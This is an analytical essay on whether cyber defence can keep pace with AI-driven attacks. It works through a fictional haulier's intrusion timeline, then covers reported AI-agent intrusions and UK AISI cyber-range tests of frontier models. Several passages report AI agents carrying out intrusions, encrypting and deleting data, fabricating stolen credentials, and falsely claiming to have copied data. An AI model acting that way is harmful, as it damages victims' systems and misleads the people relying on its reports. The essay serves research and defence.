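# Whether defence can keep pace with AI-driven cyberattacks

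## How an intrusion unfolds and what a defender must do in time

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into someone else's machines, usually to steal data, to spy, or to lock up files until the owner pays. Organisations try to keep intruders out, and to find and remove those who get in. They have limited time to do both, because an intruder left alone for long enough will generally reach what they came for.

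Attackers have long used programs for repetitive work, but the parts that call for judgement needed a person. AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the results, have begun to change that. Current agents can carry out much of an intrusion on their own. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory body on computer security, forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027. In November 2026 the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The forecast could still hold, because a skilled person may still be directing an AI-assisted attack, but it looks less secure than it did.

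Many officials and security firms conclude that human defenders will be too slow to stop AI-driven attacks and that only AI can do it. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what attackers and defenders each have to do and how long each step takes.

### From a foothold to a ransom demand

Calder Freight is a fictional haulier with 400 staff, sixty servers and a website where customers book lorries. The attacker starts from outside the network with reconnaissance, finding out which of Calder's machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. The attacker need not have singled Calder out. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, estimates that an empty server placed on the internet would receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day.

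At one o'clock on a Sunday morning, an attempt succeeds and the attacker takes control of one machine, the booking server. This initial access is called a foothold. In other intrusions it is a single employee's account. The foothold is of little use by itself, because the booking server holds no payroll records or contracts and Calder could rebuild it in a day.

So the attacker moves from the first machine to others and looks for an account with more privileges than the one they have. The usual measure of their speed is breakout time, which is the time from the first foothold to reaching another machine or gaining higher privileges. At Calder it is forty minutes. By three o'clock the attacker has an administrator's control over the whole network.

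The attacker then copies out the contracts and the payroll. At half past three, they start running ransomware, which encrypts, or scrambles, the files on every server so that Calder cannot read them without a key. The attacker waited for administrator control because holding more systems and data hostage lets them demand a larger ransom. A spy working for a government would follow much the same path but stop after copying the data and try to stay unnoticed.

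Attackers have automated some of these stages much more than others. They often gain the foothold through an automated campaign. But in ransomware attacks on companies and in state espionage, which tend to do the most harm, people still do most of the work between gaining the foothold and taking administrator control. MalwareTech explains that when security firms warn of attackers moving at "machine speed", they usually mean that AI may take over this work.

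### What the defender does meanwhile

Calder's defence that night has four stages. The first is detection, in which monitoring software on the booking server records something odd and raises an alert ten minutes after the break-in.

The alert goes to a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's alerts and decides which are real, a process called triage. Most alerts are harmless, and a company that turns on every warning in its security products can overwhelm its analysts, leaving a genuine alert in the queue while the attacker works. Calder's analyst takes twenty-five minutes to conclude that someone has broken in.

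Someone then has to decide how to respond. In many organisations the security operations centre cannot disconnect machines on its own authority, and other departments join the debate. Disconnecting the booking server stops Calder taking orders, and if the alarm is false, the security team has caused the outage. Reaching a manager at that time and getting approval takes an hour.

The last step is containment, which means cutting the intruder off, for example by isolating machines and locking accounts. It has to cover everything the intruder controls. A team may wipe the machine that raised the alert without realising the attacker has already moved to another, and an evicted attacker can return through an account left open. Calder needs twenty minutes for containment. According to MalwareTech, getting from alert to finished clean-up can take days in a real organisation, and encryption often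 begins after the team has declared a critical incident but before anyone has acted on it.

### Two races

The first race starts at the foothold. The defender wins if

*detection + triage + decision + containment < the attacker's time to reach the goal.*

Calder's four stages take 10 + 25 + 60 + 20 = 115 minutes, and the attacker needs 150 minutes to start encrypting. Calder therefore shuts the intruder out at five to three, shortly before they would have gained control of the network. If the attacker worked twice as fast, they would need only 75 minutes, and Calder would be too late to stop the encryption. It would be too late even if a perfect machine did the triage instantly, because the other three stages take 90 minutes, 60 of which are spent finding a manager.

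It therefore matters which stage a claim about speed refers to. The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn* reports that the chief technology officer of Trellix, a security vendor, called for teams to detect threats within 15 minutes. Calder easily meets that detection target but can still fail to stop the attack.

A defender can also win the first race without getting faster, by increasing the time the attacker needs, which is the right-hand side of the inequality. If the booking server has no connection to the payroll system, or if no powerful account can be reached from it, the attacker needs longer and may give up.

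The deadline for containment is debatable. The security firm CrowdStrike put the average breakout time of criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, and MalwareTech treats that as the limit for the whole chain, from first alert to containment. That is stricter than the inequality, since an attacker who has broken out has not yet stolen or encrypted anything. But after breakout the defender no longer has just one machine to isolate and must find out how many are affected, so delays in the earlier stages also make containment take longer. Attack times vary considerably around any average, so a defender will contain some intrusions in time but not others, and a fast response cannot help if nobody detects the intrusion.

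The second race starts earlier, often weeks before anyone breaks in. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working way of using that flaw. The software's maker issues a patch, a change that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines on which someone has installed it. If Calder patches fifty-nine of its sixty servers, the sixtieth is still vulnerable. The defender wins the second race if they install the patch on every machine that has the flaw before an attacker exploits it there.

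Calder had already lost this race. The maker of its booking software had published a patch twelve days before the break-in, but Calder had scheduled the installation for the end of the month. Such delays are ordinary, but they are becoming dangerous. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Defenders cannot patch a zero-day in time, because it is a vulnerability that has no fix when it is first used. They have to rely on winning the first race and stopping the intruder inside the network, since even an attacker with a zero-day starts on one machine and still has to reach something valuable.

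The first race takes minutes or hours, the second takes days or weeks, and different people run them. An AI system that finds flaws for a software maker may help a great deal in the second race without helping Calder's analyst at half past one in the morning. Evidence about one race is therefore weak evidence about the other, though public statements often fail to distinguish the two.

### What "keeping pace" can mean

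The outcome of a single race is weak evidence of which side is gaining overall. Analysts describe the overall contest in terms of the offence-defence balance, which compares the money, skilled labour or computing time an attacker needs to succeed with what a defender needs to prevent it. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, starts from the old imbalance that an attacker needs one way in while a defender has to secure all of them. It expects AI to favour attackers in the near term, but thinks the balance could shift towards defenders later with sustained investment.

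The question whether defence can "keep pace" has at least three readings, and the answers can differ.

One reading of "keeping pace" is that defenders detect, decide and contain as fast as attackers advance. Most talk of machine speed assumes this reading, probably because minutes are easy to count.

Defence can also be judged by total damage, which is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss. Suppose companies like Calder face 100 serious attempts a year and stop 95 of them. AI then makes attempts so cheap that 1,000 arrive, and better defences stop 990. The defenders' failure rate has fallen from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but break-ins have doubled from five to ten. To keep the damage from rising, they would have to stop 995.

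The remaining reading of "keep pace" is about cost. Defenders might hold damage steady only by tripling their security spending, and for a haulier with thin margins that is a kind of defeat. This reading is the closest to the offence-defence balance.

Averages can also hide differences between organisations. The NCSC expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not, and it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. Large banks could keep up while Calder falls behind. The National Academies also found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities or tracking how they change.

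### The argument and the people who make it

The case for handing defence to AI comes in pieces, and few people state all of it at once. Put in order, it runs:

1. AI makes attacks faster and cheaper.
2. Human response has a minimum time.
3. Human-led defence therefore loses.
4. Only AI can close the gap.
5. Defenders can trust AI with the job.

The third step follows from the first two only if attacks become so fast that they finish within the minimum time a human needs to respond, and if defenders have no other way to slow them down. The fourth step also has a gap, because an ordinary fixed rule can isolate a machine as soon as a certain alert fires, without a human decision or AI. People usually leave the fifth step unstated.

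The best-known official warning supports less of this argument than its reputation suggests. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statement predicts that frontier AI, the most capable models available, will transform both attack and defence, and adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This supports premise 1 and gives it a timeline. The advice that follows is mostly old, as the agencies acknowledge. Leaders should expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, tighten control over who can reach what, and rehearse for a breach with the emphasis on fast containment. The agencies also tell defenders to use AI because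 their adversaries already do, but they say that resilience cannot depend on any single technology, which is in tension with premise 4.

Dan Jarvis, the UK's Security Minister, had come closer to making the whole argument two months earlier. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) said that AI was finding flaws faster than any human team could patch them and that "we cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy." He proposed national AI defences that would work "at a speed and scale no human can match". These defences would find and fix vulnerabilities, so the speech is mainly about the second race, although the slogan sounds as if it is about the first. Security vendors tend to emphasise premise 3. *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?* (Nichols, 2026) argues that defenders cannot respond effectively while they depend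 entirely on reviews at human scale. Nichols runs the security business of Elastic, a software company, and the word "entirely" allows for teams that combine people and AI.

The NCSC is planning Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive AI agents, because it fears attackers who "move at machine speed", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, does not accept premise 5 for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that defence by AI agents is not ready to be relied on and that organisations should meanwhile keep improving their security "the traditional way". Some practitioners reject a much earlier step in the argument. Hutchins, for example, argues in MalwareTech that the measures that stop even the fastest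 attacks need no AI.

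## How fast reported AI-assisted intrusions have been

The case for AI defence begins with the claim that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper. Since late 2025, that claim has rested on real intrusions as well as forecasts. Four companies and one consultant have each described an intrusion in which AI did much of the work, and they report times for a whole attack ranging from 14 minutes to 72 hours. However, they measured from different start and end points, and all of them sell AI or security services.

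### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, discovered that someone was using Claude to break into other organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

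Human operators chose the targets. Software the group had built then split the work into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which surveyed networks, looked for flaws, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. The operators stepped in at a few fixed points to approve the move from surveying a network to breaking in, approve the use of stolen accounts, and decide which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

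Anthropic could see on its own service that the attackers had used AI, but it had to infer how far Claude had acted alone. It relied mainly on the pace, which peaked at several operations a second. Nobody can type instructions that fast, so the inference is reasonable. Its percentage for how the work was divided is less certain, because Anthropic does not explain how it measured effort, and its two worked examples suggest a smaller human share. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the copying and sorting of a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the work in both. The higher human share for the whole campaign may include choosing targets and setting up the software.

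Those two examples are the only timings in the report, and each covers a single stretch of work. Anthropic gives no time from foothold to theft for any of the break-ins, and some of Claude's work took several days. None of this was quick compared with Calder Freight's fictional attacker, who went from foothold to encryption in two and a half hours. The group seems to have gained mostly in reach, because a few people could work on many networks at once.

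Claude also made things up. It reported stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security specialists doubted the whole account. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* covered their objections and noted that AI companies might have an interest in AI taking over most cyber defence. Anthropic ends its report by urging security teams to try AI for defence, and the report includes no logs, prompts or technical traces for outsiders to check.

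### JadePuffer and the 72-hour cloud intrusion

In July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig described a case it named JadePuffer, which it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had run from start to finish. The agent entered through a server that was open to the internet, reached the victim's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. Sysdig said that no human operated the keyboard (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*), though someone presumably started the agent.

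Sysdig's evidence for AI came from code it captured during the attack. The code included the model's running explanations of its aims and choice of targets, which few human attackers would bother to write. The agent also corrected its own mistakes. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* that when one of its logins failed, the agent had a working fix 31 seconds later.

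That is the only timing in the published accounts of JadePuffer, and it covers one step. A person would usually take longer, but the timing doesn't show how long the victim had to react. Muncaster also quotes Heath Renfrow of Fenix24, a firm that helps companies recover from breaches, on what defenders lose if AI reduces several hours of an expert's work to minutes. Renfrow offered this as a supposition, not a measurement of JadePuffer.

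The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never stored it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The agent claimed to have copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. Muncaster concludes that destruction was probably the aim. The agent may instead have been attempting extortion and failed to store the key by mistake, since an attacker who wants later victims to pay too has good reason to keep it.

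Two days after that article, Muncaster (2026) reported another case in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*. Sygnia, an Israeli security firm, had investigated a lone attacker who took over much of a company's cloud systems to extort money. The attack took 72 hours, and Sygnia judged that it would have taken weeks without AI. The attacker used AI to run four jobs at once: searching for passwords and keys, securing ways back in, copying databases, and disrupting services to show the victim what the attacker could do.

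It is hard to tell how much the attacker left to the AI, because Muncaster's phrase "AI-assisted or agentic workflows" could mean anything from a person asking a chatbot for commands to software acting alone. The victim also had gaps in its monitoring, account controls and incident preparation, so some of the speed may be due to weak defences rather than AI.

### Ten hours, then fourteen minutes

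*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published in September 2026 by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the large security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack in which one person directed a set of AI agents. The person set the objectives and made the important decisions, while the agents carried out the steps, shared what they found and changed their plans as they went.

According to Unit 42's timeline, less than ten hours after breaking in from the internet, the attacker was running further work on the victim's own AI services, at the victim's expense. By then they had the highest level of access to the company's systems. They had one AI agent write an 80-page audit of the company's security and left it behind. An ordinary safeguard on changes to the company's code stopped them when they tried to plant hidden ways back in.

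Unit 42 learned about the AI partly from the attacker, who boasted about it during the ransom negotiations. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate their tools, because a frightened victim may pay sooner. But Unit 42 also found traces consistent with the attacker's claim, including simultaneous calls to several AI models, notes that agents had passed to one another, and scripts that looked machine-written.

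The shortest reported time, 14 minutes, comes from David Kennedy, a security consultant who once worked as a hacker for the US National Security Agency. In November 2026 he told CNN about a breach he was still dealing with at an unnamed customer. International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) reports his account that more than thirty AI agents got into the company, stole data and encrypted its file system in that time. The company took about four and a half hours to notice, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data*, an entry in a catalogue of AI incidents. Staff realised something was wrong only when systems produced errors, restarted and went down.

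Kennedy's 14 minutes seem to run from the agents' first probing of the company's systems to the encryption. But the agents already had working login details, and if somebody had obtained those earlier, the figure excludes the time that took. Kennedy has not named the company or the flaw, and nobody has independently verified the account. It is also unclear what a person decided during the attack, or how Kennedy counted the agents.

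If the account is right, the 14 minutes mattered less than the headlines suggested, because a team that needs four and a half hours to notice an encrypted file system would also have lost to a much slower attacker. Calder's fictional intruder took two and a half hours and would still have finished two hours before the team noticed.

### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

The attackers in these five cases assembled their own combinations of AI models and tools. ARTEX, an open-source program released in the summer of 2026, does this for its users. It connects an AI model to hacking tools and lets the model pursue a goal that the user describes in ordinary words. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack it to find its weaknesses. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI warned on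 13 November that criminals and states were using ARTEX against government agencies and dozens of industries. By then, the Chinese engineer who wrote it had withdrawn it, but copies and a commercial version were still in circulation.

The only timing in the FBI alert is that some intrusions with ARTEX went from "initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours". "Some" could refer to typical cases or the fastest on record. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, shows a footnote after the figure, so the FBI was citing someone else's research. The FBI has no security product to sell, but its alert does not provide a second, independent measurement.

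Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. One criminal went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another breach, the same attacker went from first access to bulk theft in "hours". A related criminal collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over forty companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

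It is unclear whether three hours is fast, since CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminals in 2025 was only 29 minutes. The two figures measure different things. The FBI counts from before the attacker gains a foothold until the attacker has privileged access, which can come well after breakout. At Calder, getting from breakout to privileged access took eighty minutes. Still, skilled criminals could evidently move quickly before ARTEX was known. The bigger change may be in who can carry out these attacks, since the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once.

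On 5 December the FBI widened its warning to cover AI attack tools in general. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the new notice describes campaigns, running since at least October, in which tools automate every step from the first scan to the theft of data. The FBI calls the technology "super intelligence", but US agencies now use that label for any AI. People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting on the notice.

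### What the timings are worth

| Case | Time | From and to | What people decided | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, Anthropic | 1–4 hours; 2–6 hours | Start to end of one stretch of work | Targets, break-ins, use of stolen accounts, data to take | No figure |
| JadePuffer, Sysdig via Muncaster | 31 seconds | Failed login to working fix | Nothing during the attack, according to Sysdig | No figure |
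| Cloud extortion, Sygnia via Muncaster | 72 hours | Whole attack, exact limits unclear | Unclear | "Weeks", an estimate |
| Ransomware attack, Unit 42 | Under 10 hours | Break-in to use of the victim's AI services | Objectives and consequential decisions | About two weeks, an estimate |
| Unnamed company, Kennedy via International Business Times UK | 14 minutes | First probing to encryption | Unclear | No figure |
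| ARTEX intrusions, FBI via Greig | Under 3 hours in some cases | Initial targeting to privileged access | Targets and supervision | No figure |

The fall in the listed times, from 72 hours in July to ten hours in September and 14 minutes in November, is not good evidence of a trend. The attackers wanted different things from different victims, and a fast theft from one badly guarded company does not show that the next attack will be faster. Other cases also break the sequence, such as a 2026 cloud intrusion, reported by Security Magazine, that took less than an hour from start to finish.

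The times are probably the most reliable part of these reports. Incident responders can usually reconstruct them from the victim's logs, and a firm would risk its reputation by inventing them. Firms have more freedom in choosing which event to measure from, and the most freedom in estimating how long people would have needed without AI, because nobody carried out the same attack both ways.

Unit 42's comparison shows how imprecise such an estimate can be. Two weeks is 336 calendar hours, which would make the AI-assisted attack about 34 times as fast. If Unit 42 meant ten eight-hour working days, the human time is 80 hours and the attack was about eight times as fast. Unit 42 was also comparing the attacker with several red teams, groups of security professionals who attack an organisation to test it. Red teams work methodically because their clients want to know about every weakness. A criminal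 who wants a ransom can stop at the first route that works, and would be unlikely to need two weeks. The saving in labour, which directly affects the cost of an attack, may be more impressive than the saving in time, since one attacker apparently did the work of several teams.

Commercial interest affects which cases the public hears about. Unit 42's report ends with an advertisement for its own service against AI-driven threats, and Sysdig and Sygnia sell protection against the attacks they describe. These companies have less reason to publicise AI-assisted attacks that fail early. Anthropic says in its 2026 report that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Of the five main cases, only the espionage campaign has any reported count of failures, and most of its roughly thirty targets seem to have resisted the attack.

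The public record may also understate the problem. Most victims prefer to keep quiet. Investigators often recognised AI because the attacker boasted about it or left the model's notes behind, and more careful attackers will do neither. The models in these cases were also not always the best available. Anthropic found no hacking with its most capable models, and the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, most often a cheap family from the developer DeepSeek. An attacker with a stronger model might do better than any of those in the table.

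Together, the reports give strong evidence that AI agents now carry out most of the steps in some real intrusions. Anthropic saw this on its own service, and Sysdig and Unit 42 found it on victims' networks. There is also good evidence that some attacks finish within a working day, but the evidence for attacks that finish in minutes is weaker. None of the reports gives a trustworthy figure for how much faster AI has made a given attacker.

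### Whether attacks have become more common

Faster attacks matter more if they are also more frequent, but case reports cannot show how many attacks there are. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by international experts, found that AI's effect on the frequency of attacks was unknown. AI developers could help fill this gap because they can see misuse of their own models, but so far they have published little that helps. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's 2026 report included technical details that other security teams can use, but no broader figures on how much misuse the company detects.

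Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June 2026, but Martin wrote on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is the best reason to doubt that a wave of attacks had begun, even if AI was uncovering flaws on that scale.

Official statements since then have been more worrying. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and the FBI reported a shift towards automated ones, but neither gave a public count. Both statements could be true even if criminals had only changed their tools and the total number of attacks had not risen. For example, if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a year and use AI in 50 of them one year and 400 the next, AI-assisted attacks rise eightfold while the total stays the same.

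The closest thing to a later figure is a count of ARTEX copies. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. ThreatRoundup reports a later count of 8,427 for June to late November, including 7,596 that first appeared after the developer withdrew the program. The two counts may have used different methods, so the difference between them is not a growth rate. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers. But the second count suggests that withdrawing the program did not stop its spread, and that many people can now attempt an automated attack.

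Known harm from ARTEX is smaller than those numbers might suggest. The FBI's alert mentions the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also describes a breach at the software company ConnectWise, after which the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The alert does not give the number of successful sign-ins.

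People can easily blame AI for outages it didn't cause. The FBI published its alert during a run of American outages that affected Microsoft's email service, air traffic and several banks. Officials linked none of them to ARTEX, and engineers traced several to technical faults, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026).

A flat count of attacks would not be entirely reassuring either, because one intrusion can have many victims. In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal broke into a single software provider and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. A tally of break-ins might record that as one attack. Such tallies are also delayed and incomplete. The espionage campaign became public two months after Anthropic detected it, and victims don't report spying they haven't noticed.

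## What controlled tests show about AI attackers

Reports of real intrusions rarely show how many attempts failed, how much a person helped or what the attack cost. Controlled tests can measure all three, because testers choose where an AI agent starts, give it no help and run the same attack many times. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release.

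In AISI's tests in April 2026, the best model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company in three of ten attempts. In November, a newer model took over a better-protected network in all twelve attempts. But nobody was guarding either network, so the results show what AI attackers can do when no one responds.

### Narrow tasks and the time horizon

AISI's simplest tests are narrow tasks that each test a particular skill. The model gets a small, self-contained system and has to exploit a vulnerability in it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full set has 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst who knows little about security could manage the easiest, while the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience.

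No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a later comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The news site The Decoder puts that gap within the margin of error.

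A success rate is hard to interpret without information about the difficulty of the tasks, so AISI also estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI on software tasks, uses a similar approach.

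To find a time horizon, researchers run a model on every task and plot how often it succeeds against how long the task takes a person. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so they fit a smooth falling curve to the points. METR's curve can be written as

*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)*

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls.

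Suppose a model has *h* = 60 and *k* = 1. It has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes an expert an hour. On a 15-minute task, *t / h* is a quarter, so *p* is 1 / 1.25, or 80 per cent. Its 50 per cent horizon is therefore an hour and its 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. It would complete a four-hour task one time in five, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

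AISI mostly reports the 80 per cent horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. It estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, on tasks like those in its test set. The time the model itself takes can be very different. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 needed 10 minutes and 22 seconds for a task that AISI thought would take an expert about 12 hours. Models also fail at some tasks that people do quickly, so the horizon is only a rough guide to whether a model can do a particular task.

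### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI estimates how fast AI is progressing by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year (2^(12/4.7)), so a 16-minute horizon would reach about 94 minutes. With the earlier estimate of an 8-month doubling time, it would reach about 45 minutes.

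AISI checked whether its estimate depended on any single model by leaving each one out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The real uncertainty is wider, because every recalculation used the same tasks and the same human completion times. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

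Later models were too capable for the test to measure precisely. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell how far above, or whether they marked the start of a faster trend. A model's horizon is estimated from how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and a model that hardly ever fails shows no such decline.

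AISI allows 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare old and new models under the same conditions. This limit probably makes progress look slower than it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found across seven sets of tests that newer models usually make better use of large token budgets. A fixed limit can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's.

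Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's estimated doubling time as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The more recent figure implies about 4.3-fold growth a year, somewhat slower than AISI's 5.9-fold. The difference deserves little weight because such estimates rest on few models and few long tasks. Both groups found that progress had sped up.

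Lyptus also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a longer 50 per cent horizon when given more tokens, rising from 3.1 hours with two million to 10.5 hours with ten million. On Lyptus's recent trend, the same gain would take about ten months of model progress, so an attacker who can pay for five times as many tokens may not have to wait for the next model.

Horizons are much harder to compare between studies than doubling times. In June 2025, Sean Peters's *extending cyber task horizons* found a doubling time of about five months, close to the later estimates, but put the best models' 50 per cent horizon at only six minutes. Going from six minutes to Lyptus's three hours by February 2026 would take nearly five doublings in eight months, far faster than any of these trends. More likely, the results differ because the studies used different tasks and rules. Peters, for example, gave each model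 a single attempt.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Real attackers have to complete many such tasks in sequence. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack and could never retry, it would finish about once in 1,260 attempts. To finish six times in ten, it would need a chance of more than 98 per cent at each step. Models can retry, so the outcome of a long attack depends heavily on whether they notice a failed step and recover from it.

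AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about twenty machines in four separate sections, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network but no login details, and has a budget of 100 million tokens, forty times the limit on the narrow tasks. AISI counts how many steps each attempt completes and how many attempts reach the end. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the model learns whether it has finished but gets no feedback on partial progress.

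AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. AISI repeated this figure in later reports, but it is still an estimate, unlike the human times for many of the narrow tasks.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs plants and machinery. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model again starts with initial access. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges.

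In a test AISI reported in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

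AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and later reported 3.

These counts are imprecise because each is based on only ten attempts. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and one that succeeds 6 times, from 26 to 88 per cent. Luck alone could explain the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

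That average kept rising. In the summer, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The two most reliable models finished 6 and 7 times out of 10. The Last Ones would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

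### Adding defences, but no defenders

The Last Ones is an easy target. Its designers planted a route through the network, so attackers could be sure that one existed. It has no defensive software or security team, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Nobody carries out the defensive steps from Calder Freight's night, which are detecting the intruder, judging the alert, deciding what to do and containing the attack.

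In April, AISI said it would build ranges with monitoring, protective software and real-time response by people or systems, and it has since built ranges with some of these defences. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first, Doing Life, as a small corporate network with real-time antivirus on every machine. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These differences are too small to rank the two models. The results also don't compare the best models from each country or company, since Anthropic has a more capable model than Mythos 5 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude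 Mythos 5*, 2026).

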